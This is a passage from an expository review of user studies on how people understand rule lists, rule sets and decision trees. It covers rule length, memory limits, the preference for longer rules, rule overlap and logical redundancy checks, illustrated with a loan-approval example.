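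Participants' ratings mostly showed the same pattern as answer times. In the earlier study, each additional line lowered the rating of the rule set by just under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. These ratings may partly reflect pay, since online workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner.

The type of question often mattered more than the size of the model. In the later study's experiments on model size, participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a replaced fact than forward simulation questions, and made more errors. Eight extra lines added only eight or nine seconds. The ranking of the three kinds of complexity stayed the same across tasks and domains, which makes it more credible as a general guide. But it comes from people who could handle logical rules after a few practice questions, and the medical questions were about fictional aliens, so participants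 had no expert knowledge to draw on.

### The depth of a tree and its number of leaves

Decision trees offer a more direct way to study rule length, because the number of tests on the way to a leaf (its depth) is the length of that leaf's rule. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) surveyed 69 people (students, data-mining researchers and other computer specialists), 52 of whom answered all 98 questions. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves and sorted animals into seven classes, such as mammals and birds, using familiar features such as feathers and milk.

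Respondents classified animals, identified which features would have to change for an animal to move to another class, and checked statements against a tree. They also looked for unusual properties, such as a bird being unable to fly. The researchers recorded each question's depth, which is the depth of the deepest leaf a person must reach to answer it.

Question depth mattered most. On the classification task, greater depth significantly increased answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated difficulty in 16 of 18, with the number of leaves and the number of branches per node held as constant as possible. The number of leaves had a weaker effect, mainly on nontrivial questions. Respondents classified about 98% of animals correctly, and greater depth did not reduce their accuracy. Finding unusual properties requires scanning the whole tree. Respondents found only 73% of them, and the number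 of leaves mattered more on this task.

Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most common and most important cases near the top of a tree, where the rules are short. The loan tree needs one test to classify applicants who have missed two or more payments and three or four tests to classify everyone else, so it follows this advice only if many applicants have missed that many payments. The advice doesn't apply directly to a rule set, because a reader has to check the other rules even when a short one applies.

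The researchers also compared measures of size with respondents' ratings of 11 trees. One measure adds up the depths of all the leaves, with an optional weight for each:

c₁ = Σ wₗdₗ,

where dₗ is the depth of leaf l and wₗ is its weight. If every weight is 1, c₁ equals the total number of conditions when the paths are written out as rules, which is 18 for the loan tree. If each weight is the share of cases that reach the leaf, c₁ is the average number of tests per case.

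With all weights set to 1, c₁ had a correlation of 0.74 with average rated difficulty, compared with 0.97 for the number of leaves and 0.57 for the depth of the tree. A second measure, which adds up the number of branches at each node along every path, had a correlation of 0.90, or 0.94 when weighted by the share of cases. The number of rules predicted how hard people thought a whole model was, but the length of the relevant rule better predicted how long they took to answer a question about it. The 0.97 correlation is less impressive because it comes from averaged opinions about only 11 small trees, and Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending their results to large ones.

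In the survey, checking a negated statement made questions harder than any change in tree size or question depth did. Data-mining researchers found 89% of the unusual properties, compared with 64% for students. Everyone knew enough about animals, so the researchers' advantage came from knowing how to read trees. A doctor without that experience might perform more like the students.

### Grouping values within a condition

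Wang's multi-value rules group values that lead to the same prediction, which reduces the number of rules. To test whether this helps readers, Wang gave an online quiz to 70 undergraduates in a machine-learning class, 66 of whom passed a screening question about rules. Each student saw one model from each of five learning methods and used each to predict whether two credit card customers would default. Wang recorded the answers and the total time, including time spent understanding the model.

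| Learning method | Average number of conditions | Average number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Value Rule Sets | 10 | 5 |
| Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists | 15 | 10 |
| Bayesian Rule Sets | 17 | 8 |
| RIPPER | 23 | 12 |
| Classification Based on Associations | 35 | 6 |

Students were fastest with Multi-Value Rule Sets, taking less than half as long as with either RIPPER or Classification Based on Associations, the two methods with the most conditions. They were most accurate with Multi-Value Rule Sets and Bayesian Rule Sets, and least accurate with Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists, even though those lists had the second-fewest conditions. Wang suspects that the "else if" structure made the lists harder to use. If so, counting the conditions above each rule as part of that rule would have better reflected their difficulty.

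The test doesn't show whether grouping values helped in itself, because the multi-value models also had fewer conditions and features. The counting method also favored them, since a condition that lists several values counts as one. Wang gives an example model that predicts teenage delinquency from questionnaire answers. It has two rules and four conditions, but the conditions contain eight answer options, such as "All of them" and "Refused to Answer". The same model would have six rules and twelve conditions if each condition listed only one option.

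A more recent experiment, reported in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026), separated grouping from shortening. Participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. In a simplified version of the flower task, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. Flowers that live in water or mud need water. Grouping simplified the explanations by replacing the particular habitat with "water or mud", and removal shortened them by dropping the spiky leaves, because every flower in the task had them.

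Saribatur and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see explanations that were full, grouped, shortened, or both grouped and shortened. For each kind of plant, participants studied two examples with explanations and then classified six new cases without explanations. Grouping significantly improved accuracy, and shortening significantly reduced answer time.

Grouping may have helped as much by adding information as by shortening the explanation. Readers can learn from "water or mud" that either habitat counts, but a full explanation of one flower that lives in water includes only water. Removing conditions carries a risk that the experiment could not expose, because the shortened rule matches the full one only for the cases the researchers considered. It would wrongly predict a scent for a smooth-leaved flower that met the other conditions. Any rule shortened because a condition made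 no difference in past cases could be wrong in future ones for the same reason.

### Working memory and the limit of seven

Working memory holds the information people keep in mind while doing a task. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that its capacity is about seven items. Wang cites this figure ("7±2") as a reason to limit the number of features in a model, and a reader could easily turn it into a maximum of seven rules.

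Miller's figure doesn't translate into a number of rules, however, because an item can be large or small. As Lage and colleagues explain, the letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to someone who sees only letters, but three to someone who recognizes the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. The loan model has three items if an item is a rule, five if it is a condition and four if it is a feature. An experienced loan officer might think of R2 as a single idea, a heavily indebted applicant in a new job, while a newcomer has to keep track of two tests.

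Readers have to remember the facts of the case, their place in the rules and any intermediate results, but not the rules themselves, which are in front of them. This could explain why named concepts made the task so much harder. A participant had to work out that coughing meant "windy", remember that, and then search the other lines for "windy". An extra ordinary rule gives the reader more to scan but little more to remember, which fits the finding that extra lines slowed participants but seldom made them less accurate.

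None of these experiments found a sharp limit at seven. Lage and colleagues detected no significant loss of accuracy with ten lines. Piltaver and colleagues asked people to rate trees with up to ten leaves, and the average rating for every tree was easier than "difficult to comprehend". A threshold could still exist, because the two studies of alien meals and medicines each used only three model lengths, too few to tell a gradual decline from a sudden one, and none of the experiments went much beyond ten rules. "At most seven rules" may be a sensible convention, but the evidence doesn't show that people can't understand more.

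*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) summarizes a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues of explanations that list the concepts an image model relies on. The study recommended at most 32 concepts per explanation. The largest share of participants preferred fewer than 16, and accuracy was highest with at most 8. The last figure is close to Miller's, but people don't have to combine the concepts in these lists with "and" and "or" as they do the conditions of a rule.

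In the experiments behind *Rules or Weights?*, participants were significantly less accurate at forward simulation when they had to recall a decision tree's rules than when they could read them. A nurse who has to remember a triage rule may therefore need a much shorter model than an auditor with a printed copy. In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues study this problem by training people to classify cases themselves. They look for the subset of a tree's rules that is most worth teaching, because each additional rule teaches learners more but also increases the risk of overloading them.

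## When experts and lay readers prefer longer rules

People apply shorter rules faster, but they don't always find them more convincing. Lay readers have sometimes picked the longer of two rules that perform about equally well. Doctors have complained that learned models used too little information about the patient. Shortening rules to make them easier to understand may therefore make them less plausible.

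### Rules that separate and rules that describe

The rule "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" has a single condition, which is enough to tell elephants from other animals. But it describes elephants poorly because it leaves out their size, gray skin, big ears and tusks. Fürnkranz and colleagues take this example from the distinction between discriminative and characteristic rules that the machine-learning researcher Ryszard Michalski drew in 1983. A discriminative rule separates a class from the others with as few features as possible, while a characteristic rule lists everything the members of a class share.

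A separating rule goes from a feature to the class (if trunk, then elephant), while a describing rule goes from the class to its features (if elephant, then heavy, large, gray, big-eared, with tusks and a trunk). To classify animals with the description, someone has to reverse it and require all the features at once. The reversed rule separates elephants from other animals no better than the trunk alone does, and it misses any elephant without tusks. People may still find it more convincing because it matches what they picture when they think of an elephant.

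A well-known dataset of 8,124 mushrooms shows how much the two styles can differ. Fürnkranz and colleagues print two rule lists for recognizing poisonous mushrooms, learned with different criteria for choosing conditions. One has 11 rules and 13 conditions, and its largest rule is "if the odor is foul, poisonous". The other has 7 rules and 35 conditions, and its largest rule requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. Both lists cover 3,916 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues think the longer rules look more convincing. Not every reader would agree, since a foul smell, unlike a white veil, is itself a reason for suspicion.

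Adding a condition that made no difference in past cases carries the same risk as removing one. Suppose every past applicant with two or more missed payments also had less than 10,000 in savings. The bank could then add "savings < 10,000" to R1 without changing which past applicants the rule covers, and the rule would describe people who miss payments more fully. But it would no longer cover applicant C, who has two missed payments and 12,000 in savings.

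### Which of two rules is more plausible?

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people prefer shorter rules by asking online workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada to compare learned rules in pairs. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule for the same class, with similar coverage. Participants rated which rule was more plausible on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. In one pair, the shorter rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, and the longer rule was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, one ring and a brown spore print.

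The researchers chose subjects on which people could understand a rule but not check it. For example, one rule about countries predicted a low risk of traffic accidents for Serbo-Croatian-speaking countries established in 2006. Participants first had to pass a quiz with two rules that differed only in the order of their conditions, so a careful reader should have had no preference.

The results below are rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between the difference in rule length and people's preference. τ ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means people tended to prefer the longer rule. The last column comes from a second experiment, which added a check that participants understood "and".

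| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgments | Correlation | Correlation after the check on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 (n.s.) | – |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 (n.s.) | – |

People preferred longer rules in two of the four subjects and did not significantly prefer shorter rules in any. The effect was fairly strong for mushrooms, where the correlation between the difference in length and the preference for the longer rule was 0.37. This means that when two judgments are compared, leaving ties aside, the one with the greater difference in length also shows the stronger preference for the longer rule about 68% of the time.

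The mushroom result is less secure than it looks, because its 250 judgments cover only ten pairs of rules. The analysis counted each judgment separately, so much of the correlation could come from a couple of pairs in which the longer rule happened to mention something persuasive. The traffic result, which comes from eight times as many pairs, shows almost no correlation.

### The conjunction fallacy and the word "and"

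Fürnkranz and colleagues looked to psychology for an explanation, starting with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then had to say whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller. This is the conjunction fallacy, because two things can never be more likely together than one of them alone:

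P(teller and feminist | description) ≤ P(teller | description).

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. A describing rule might benefit in the same way, since it resembles the class more closely than a separating rule does.

The Linda problem is only loosely parallel to rules, however. Its extra detail is part of what people are asked to predict, so it can only lower the probability, whereas adding a condition to a rule can make the prediction more or less reliable. For instance, applicants with high debt may well default more often if they are also new in their jobs. Preferring the longer rule is therefore not a logical error in itself, but it would be an error to think that it covers more people.

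Some readers may think that every extra condition in a rule brings in more cases, because "and" is ambiguous in everyday language. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites both groups, not just the colleagues who are friends. In an experiment on the Linda problem, about a quarter of the participants who shaded a diagram to show how they understood "and" shaded both groups in full.

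The second experiment was designed to rule this out. The quiz now included pairs in which one rule had conditions that excluded each other, so no case could satisfy it. Participants had to prefer the other rule. The share who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for quality of living and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, even though the printed rules stated that all the conditions applied "simultaneously". Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for quality of living and shrank only somewhat for mushrooms.

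Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude that misreading "and" explains part of the preference for longer rules. That is plausible, but a harder quiz also removes careless participants, who may differ from the rest in other ways. It may also teach participants, who saw the correct answers afterward. The experiment did not measure how individual participants read "and" in the rules they judged, but it does show that something besides this misreading made the longer mushroom rules attractive.

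### Confidence, support and the neglect of sample size

So far participants had seen no figures on how well the rules performed. Learning software usually prints two. Let a be the number of cases that a rule covers and classifies correctly, b the number it covers and classifies wrongly, and N the number of cases in the data. Then

confidence = a / (a + b) and support = a / N.

One pair of rules in the experiments came from data on 2,000 films. The rule "if the film is in English, its rating is bad" covered 995 films and was right about 518 of them, so its confidence was 52% and its support, measured against all 2,000 films, was 26%. With the added condition that the film came out in 2010, the rule covered 55 films, of which 29 had bad ratings. Confidence rose to 53% and support fell to 1.5%. Some programs give support as a count instead, which would be 518 for the shorter rule and 29 for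 the longer one.

The longer rule looks slightly better, but its 53% rests on so few films that the difference means nothing. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 55% for the shorter rule and 40% to 66% for the longer one. (Such an interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, and it has nothing to do with the confidence of a rule beyond the name.)

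Psychologists have found that people pay too little attention to sample size. In a classic problem, a large and a small hospital each record the days on which more than 60% of newborns are boys, and participants are asked which hospital records more such days. Only 22% correctly chose the small hospital, where percentages vary more because there are fewer births.

In their third experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed participants the confidence and support (number of cases) for each film rule, and participants again neglected support. Preference correlated with confidence at 0.24, but not significantly with support (−0.08). Without the figures, neither correlation differed significantly from zero, so seeing the confidence figures very likely caused the preference for rules with higher confidence. The experiment covered only films and asked about plausibility. Someone might find a rule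 plausible without regarding it as well supported, so the result doesn't show that people would ignore support if asked which rule to rely on.

Neglect of sample size can't explain why participants preferred longer mushroom rules, because they saw no figures. It is more likely to matter in ordinary use of rule-learning software, where the analyst sees each rule's confidence. Each added condition narrows a rule to a smaller group, which makes high confidence easier to reach by chance.

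### Conditions that carry a rule

People may also prefer longer rules partly because a longer rule has more chances to include a condition they find convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues had other workers rate how relevant various features and conditions were, and compared the ratings with the earlier preferences. For quality of living, people tended to prefer the rule that contained the single most relevant condition (a correlation of 0.31). For mushrooms, preference had a correlation of 0.27 with the relevance of a rule's most relevant feature, but −0.11 with the average relevance of its features. One convincing condition may therefore be enough to make people prefer a rule, whatever else it contains. However, the ratings for mushroom features came from only 31 people, and the relevance of features made no difference for traffic accidents.

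Rules also seem more plausible when their conditions belong together. In earlier work by Heiko Paulheim, people tended to trust a rule that predicted a high quality of living for a city that was a European capital of culture and had many book publishers. Replacing the publishers with airlines founded in the city made the rule less plausible, even though it had the same number of conditions, because the conditions no longer seemed related.

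### Biases that pull in both directions

The psychology of judgment offers many more possible explanations. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) examines how each of twenty biases and related mental shortcuts might affect someone reading rules. Several would make longer rules more attractive, but others would make them less attractive.

| Bias | What psychologists found | Likely effect on readers of rules |
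|---|---|---|
| Information bias | People judged a medical test worth doing even when no result could change the treatment | Irrelevant conditions seem useful, which favors longer rules |
| Averaging | People judged the chance of several things together as roughly the average of their separate chances | An extra condition doesn't seem to make a rule narrower, which favors longer rules |
| Confusion of the inverse | About half of participants mostly gave the probability of the evidence given the class when asked for the reverse | A description seems to be a good test for the class, which favors longer rules |
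| Weak evidence effect | Weak evidence of guilt made people less likely to believe in guilt | A feeble extra condition damages a strong rule, which favors shorter rules |
| Ambiguity aversion | People preferred bets with known odds | A condition the reader doesn't understand counts against a rule, which favors shorter rules when the extra conditions are obscure |

Information bias could explain a preference for longer rules, and the weak evidence effect could explain a preference for shorter ones. Nothing in the list of biases predicts which will be stronger for a given reader, so the list can explain almost any result after the fact. Kliegr and colleagues acknowledge that applying these biases to rules is speculative. The biases were found in experiments, but their application to rules rests mostly on the reviewers' own experience in machine learning.

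Fürnkranz and colleagues also tested the recognition heuristic. Many Westerners asked whether Hong Kong or Chongqing is larger choose Hong Kong because they have heard of it, although Chongqing has about four times as many inhabitants. Readers might similarly favor a rule that mentions something familiar. The researchers estimated familiarity from how central a topic was in Wikipedia's network of links, and found no significant correlation with plausibility. Links between articles may be a poor measure of what online workers recognize, so this result does not rule out the idea.

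### Doctors who found learned rules too short

Experts had raised the same complaint long before these experiments. Kononenko describes it in *Machine Learning for Medical Diagnosis*, which draws on years of work with physicians in Slovenia. Algorithms that learn decision trees usually prune them, cutting off lower branches to avoid fitting noise in the data. This leaves short paths with only a few features. Physicians could follow such trees easily, and the features near the top often matched their own knowledge. But in many cases they felt that the tree described the diagnoses very poorly and didn't tell them enough.

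They preferred the explanations of a naive Bayesian classifier, which adds up the evidence from every feature as if the features were independent within each class. The evidence that a feature value V gives for a class C is

log₂ [P(C | V) / P(C)] bits.

If 40% of all patients recover without complications and 80% of those with a certain feature do, that feature adds one bit in favor, because the probability doubles. Features that lower the probability count against. Kononenko shows a table of this kind for a patient with a broken hip who was correctly predicted to recover without complications. The table comes from a variant of the method that can also combine features, and its 15 lines total about two bits in favor and one against. Physicians felt that this resembled how they reach a diagnosis.

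In a study of sports injuries, an expert's wish for more information was a fair criticism of the model rather than a bias. Zelič, Kononenko and colleagues, in *Induction of decision trees and Bayesian classification*, used 118 patient records with 49 features and 30 groups of diagnoses. The expert physician objected that the trees ignored significant information about the patient. The trees were also less accurate, at 58% to 63% compared with 69% for the best naive Bayesian classifier. On 20 new patients, the classifier was right 70% of the time and the tree 47%. One kind of tree had about 21 leaves on average, so at least nine of the 30 groups could never be its main prediction.

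The comparison provides only limited evidence about length. Only one physician judged the sports-injury models, and Kononenko's account of other doctors relies largely on discussions with them. The Bayesian classifier's accuracy advantage in the sports study also depended on blurring the thresholds for numerical features. With sharp thresholds, it scored 59%, about the same as the trees.

More importantly, the doctors were not choosing between a short rule and a long one. When a model adds up features, as a points score does, one feature can make up for another, but a rule applies only when all its conditions hold. A doctor who wants a model to consider fifteen features might still dislike a rule that required all fifteen.

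### Students and the subjects they knew

The effect of length may depend on what readers already know. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study in which Allahyari and Lavesson had 100 students compare models learned from two datasets. The students probably knew a fair amount about labor agreements, the subject of one dataset, and little about prescribing contact lenses, the subject of the other. They found larger models more understandable for labor agreements and smaller ones more so for contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that the additional steps and features helped readers who could relate them to something familiar and burdened those who could not.

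That explanation is reasonable, but two datasets can differ in many ways besides familiarity. The models also came from six algorithms, some producing trees and others rules, so they differed in more than size. And the students reported what they found understandable without having to apply the models.

The mushroom experiment seems to contradict this, since people who presumably knew little about mushrooms preferred longer rules. Both results can be true, because the students judged how understandable the models were and the online workers judged how plausible the rules were. None of the experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues included experts, so they can't show whether mycologists would share this preference.

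### When the more convincing rule is less reliable

A designer should choose decision rules by how well they perform on cases not used in training, and judge their plausibility separately. If two rules perform equally well on new cases, there is little harm in letting experts pick the one they find more convincing. If the more convincing rule performs worse, adding conditions just to make the model persuasive would increase readers' trust in a worse model.

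When an expert complains that a rule is too short, the designer should ask which feature is missing and test whether including it improves the predictions. In the sports-injury study, models that used more information did predict better. If the extra feature makes no difference, the designer can show it next to the rule instead of inside it. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a method by Gamberger and Lavrač that adds "supporting factors" to a rule. These are features that are distributed very differently among the classes but play no part in the decision. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these factors. For R1, the screen might add that most past applicants with two missed payments also had little in savings. This must be clearly labelled as background, or a refused applicant may conclude that saving more would have changed the result.

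Showing the uncertainty in a rule's confidence can correct the advantage that rules based on few cases have. Kliegr and colleagues give the example of one film rule with 80% confidence and 10% support, and another with 90% confidence and 1% support. In a collection of 1,000 films, the first would be correct for 100 of the 125 films it covers, and the second for about 10 of 11. A standard 95% interval (Wilson's) runs from 72% to 86% for the first rule and from 62% to 98% for the second. Sorting by the lower end of the interval instead of by confidence puts the better-supported rule first.

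Kliegr and colleagues also recommend giving counts, such as "80 out of 100", instead of percentages, because people reason better with counts in other tasks. This may not be enough, since participants in the film experiment saw both the full counts and the percentage and still responded only to the confidence. A designer could also leave out rules that cover too few cases, so that readers aren't swayed by them.

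Clearer wording can prevent some misreadings of "and". "Refuse if both of these are true" is harder to misread than a bare "and", and a running count shows how each condition narrows the group. If 300 of 2,000 past applicants had high debt and 80 of those were also new in their jobs, R2 can be shown with "300" next to its first condition and "80" next to its second. Kliegr and colleagues suggest a similar display, with the number of cases that meet each condition, to keep readers from assuming that all conditions matter equally. They caution that such remedies have had little testing, so a designer should use a few forward simulation questions to check whether the intended readers understand the rules better.

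## What happens when rules overlap or depend on their order

A reader can interpret a short rule on its own only if no earlier rule in a list, and no conflicting rule in a set, changes what it decides. Designers can prevent both problems by adding conditions to the rules, but this makes the rules longer.

### Rewriting the loan rules

In the list R1, R2, R3, an applicant reaches R3 only if neither R1 nor R2 applies. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, write this out for any list. If Lₖ stands for the conditions of the k-th rule, that rule decides a case when

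not L₁ and not L₂ and … and not Lₖ₋₁ and Lₖ.

For R3 this gives

not (missed payments ≥ 2) and not (debt ≥ 45% and job < 2 years) and savings ≥ 10,000 and missed payments ≤ 2.

The first negation only lowers R3's limit to one missed payment. The second is more awkward because R2 doesn't apply if an applicant has debt below 45% of income or at least two years in the job, and a single rule can't express that "or".

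In a rule set, R3 keeps its two printed conditions but conflicts with both R1 and R2. The bank can remove both conflicts by rewriting R3:

- R3a: if savings ≥ 10,000 and missed payments ≤ 1 and debt < 45% of income, approve.

R3a has three conditions instead of two, and it leaves out some applicants whom the list approves. Take someone with one missed payment, a debt of 50% of income, three years in the job and 11,000 in savings. R2 doesn't apply because of the three years, and R3a doesn't apply because of the debt, so the application goes to the loan officer. To approve it, the bank needs another rule:

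- R3b: if savings ≥ 10,000 and missed payments ≤ 1 and job ≥ 2 years, approve.

With the same default, the rules in the set R1, R2, R3a, R3b can be applied in any order, without a tie-break, and still produce exactly the same decisions as the list. But the set has nine conditions, while the list has five.

The extra length is hard to avoid. Two rules for different classes can both apply to the same case unless they require incompatible values of a shared feature, as R1 and R3a do with missed payments. R2 and the original R3 share no features, so one applicant can satisfy both. (The exception is when known links between features make certain combinations impossible.) Shorter rules tend to share fewer features, so more of them will conflict.

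### Overlap within one class

R3a and R3b overlap, since an applicant with low debt and a long time in the job may satisfy both. The overlap does little harm because both rules predict "approve", so the bank needs no tie-break, and either rule is a complete reason for the approval.

Preventing this kind of overlap can make a rule set much longer. Suppose a bank refuses any applicant who shows at least one of ten warning signs. Ten rules with one condition each express the policy, and they overlap whenever an applicant shows two signs. A decision tree, whose paths never overlap, has to test the signs one after another, so its ten refusal paths contain 55 conditions instead of ten when written as rules. An applicant who shows only the last sign reaches a leaf through ten conditions, nine of which record signs that the applicant doesn't have. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling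 Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that every tree for a policy of this form contains such a path.

Overlap within a class can still mislead someone who wants a different decision. A person with three missed payments, high debt and a new job satisfies both R1 and R2. A clerk who quotes only R1 gives a valid reason for the refusal, but clearing the missed payments would not change the decision, because R2 would still apply. The rules may also assign the class different probabilities, which is why Yang and van Leeuwen accept overlaps only where those probabilities are compatible.

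The harm is greater in models that add rules up, such as RuleFit and FIGS, where each rule that applies raises or lowers a total. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* points out, in a 2026 analysis of fitted models, that rules on the same features can apply together with opposite effects, so no single rule gives the model's conclusion about those features. Rules can also nest. If one rule adds to the risk at two missed payments, another at three and another at four, the reader has to sum them and finds no clear boundary.

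Order also matters only between rules for different classes. Swapping R1 and R2 in the loan list changes no one's result. In the Broward County list that Rudin presents, all three rules above the final line predict an arrest, so a lawyer can read each on its own, as in a rule set. A list that keeps switching between classes is much harder to read, because each switch adds exclusions that the reader must remember when reading later rules.

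### A user study of a set and a list

The best-known evidence that people understand rule sets better than rule lists comes from Lakkaraju and colleagues. They recruited 47 students from a Stanford data-mining course, all familiar with "and", "or" and if-then-else statements. Each student saw either a rule set or a rule list for diagnosing diseases. One algorithm had learned the set and another had learned the list, both from the same patient records. The students did the two tasks described earlier, answering ten true-or-false questions about partly described patients and writing two descriptions of the patients with a given disease.

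| Measure | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false answers that were correct | 97% | 82% |
| Seconds per true-or-false question | 28 | 36 |
| Descriptions that were correct | 81% | 17% |
| Seconds per correct description | 113 | 397 |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

The students with the list got 18% of the true-or-false questions wrong, compared with 3% for the other group. The gap was even larger for the descriptions, but the times and word counts for the list are based on very few answers. If the two groups were about equal in size, the students wrote fewer than 50 descriptions from the list, and only about eight were correct.

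The students' errors help explain the gap. Students with the set sometimes described only one of several rules for a disease, or left out a condition. Students with the list also forgot that earlier rules had removed some patients, or brought other diseases into the description. One kind of answer was that a patient without a lung cancer diagnosis probably had depression. With both models, students mostly wrote down possible conditions without connecting them, which is correct for a rule set but not for most lists.

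However, the two models differed in content as well as structure. The set that Lakkaraju and colleagues report for the medical data had 12 rules and covered all six diseases, while the list had 11 rules and left out two rare blood cancers. The list's rules averaged 8.46 conditions, compared with 3.17 for the set, but that average counts the conditions in all earlier rules as part of each rule. If the list's rules were equally long, each had only about 1.4 conditions as printed. The students with the list therefore probably had less text to read and still did worse, which makes the "else if" structure a likelier cause than length. The study can't show how much of the gap was due to that structure.

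The list may also have been unusually difficult. In the example that Lakkaraju and colleagues print from the same data, the rules are for lung cancer, depression, diabetes, depression, diabetes, depression and diabetes, in that order. To describe the patients with depression, a reader has to combine three rules, each with different exclusions. A list that grouped the rules by disease would require much less of this.

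The questions also favored the set. Each started from a disease or from incomplete facts about a patient, and none asked students to classify a patient whose facts were all known, which is the task where a list should do best.

A more serious problem is that students given the set could ignore some interactions between rules. In the printed example set, one rule assigns lung cancer to smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness. Another assigns diabetes to smokers aged 60 or over whose body mass index exceeds a threshold. A 65-year-old smoker may satisfy both, and the tie-break alone then determines the diagnosis. The marking guidelines mentioned neither the tie-break nor the default, which decided 14% to 22% of cases. A description could therefore be marked correct and still be wrong about which patients the model assigns to the disease, whereas a description of the list had to include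 the effects of earlier rules.

The advantage for sets is probably real, given the size of the gap and the pattern of errors. Wang's students also did worst with a list, though again with different rules. But the study measures how well people read printed rules more than how well they can predict what the whole model does.

### No experiment varies overlap alone

None of these experiments isolates the effect of overlap. Lage and colleagues varied other properties of their rule sets. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) describes another test with both sets and lists, in which each learning method again produced its own rules. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) keeps the content of the rules fixed and studies their visual presentation. Designers of learning algorithms have mostly assumed that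 small overlap makes rules easier to interpret, which *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) calls "common sense".

A fair test could use three versions of the loan model: the list R1, R2, R3; the set R1, R2, R3a, R3b; and the original set with a stated tie-break that ranks refusals first. Researchers could give each version to a different group and ask all three groups to classify complete cases and describe classes. Because the versions make identical decisions, any difference between the groups' results would come from the form of the model. Until someone runs such a test, a designer who lengthens rules to remove conflicts can't know whether readers gain more than they lose.

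### Checking rules by logic

Whether a rule set contains conflicts is a question that needs no human subjects. Siala and colleagues treat it as a problem of satisfiability, which asks whether any combination of values makes a group of conditions true together. Let Lᵢ and Lⱼ be the conditions of two rules, and let B be background knowledge about which cases are possible. The rules overlap exactly when

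B and Lᵢ and Lⱼ

is satisfiable. For R1 and R3, the question is whether an applicant can have at least two missed payments, at most two missed payments and at least 10,000 in savings. Applicant C does, so the rules conflict. For R1 and R3a, the applicant would need at least two missed payments and at most one, so a conflict is impossible.

Background knowledge can rule out an apparent conflict between rules that test different features. In an example from Siala and colleagues, an unemployed person can't have a salary above 50,000, so a rule about unemployed people and a rule about people with such salaries never apply to the same person.

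To check a whole rule set for overlaps, a program tests every pair of rules that predict different classes. It can also test whether the default is ever needed, which is true if some possible case matches no rule. Applicant B in the loan model is such a case.

This kind of check covers all possible cases. Huang and Marques-Silva, in *From Decision Trees to Explained Decision Sets*, criticize Lakkaraju and colleagues for limiting overlap only on the training data, but *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) still defines overlap as a number of data points. Both measures are useful, because the logical check finds conflicts that no past applicant has triggered, and the count indicates how often a conflict is likely to matter.

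The same method finds unnecessary material. A rule is redundant if other rules for the same class already cover every case it covers. If the bank added "if missed payments ≥ 4, refuse", R1 would make the new rule redundant. A single condition can be redundant for two reasons:

- **The rest of the rule guarantees it.** If only people aged 18 or over can have a salary, a rule that requires a salary doesn't also need "age > 10". Siala and colleagues call this local redundancy.
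- **Other rules cover the cases it excludes.** The condition on missed payments in path 2 of the loan tree is an example, since path 1 refuses everyone it excludes. This is global redundancy.

Removing a logically redundant condition doesn't change the result for any possible case, so it is safer than removing a condition only because it made no difference in past data.

### When one rule is a sufficient reason

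If no other rule can conflict with the rule that applies, the applicant's values on the features in that rule guarantee the decision. Siala and colleagues prove that if there are also no redundant conditions, none of those features can be left out, at least for rules that test for exact values. The reader can then take the explanation directly from the rule.

When rules conflict, the reader also has to know how the conflict is resolved. If the bank always ranks R1 above R3, R1 remains a sufficient reason for refusal, but R3 is still not a sufficient reason for approval.

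In an ordered rule list, the shortest sufficient reason for a decision may not appear in the rule that applies. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva give an example with the following structure. The first rule refuses anyone with features A and B, the second approves anyone without feature C, and the last refuses everyone else. The first rule refuses an applicant with all three features, but C alone guarantees the refusal because the only rule that approves anyone requires C to be absent.

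They prove that no algorithm can find minimal sufficient reasons quickly for every list unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The problem is also hard for rule sets, but not for trees. This hardness is a worst-case result, and on 360 lists of 6 to 2,055 rules, their program found all the minimal reasons for every case within half an hour per list. A computer can therefore explain a long list quite well, though a person reading it may have no practical way to do so.

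### Conflicts in the output of common tools

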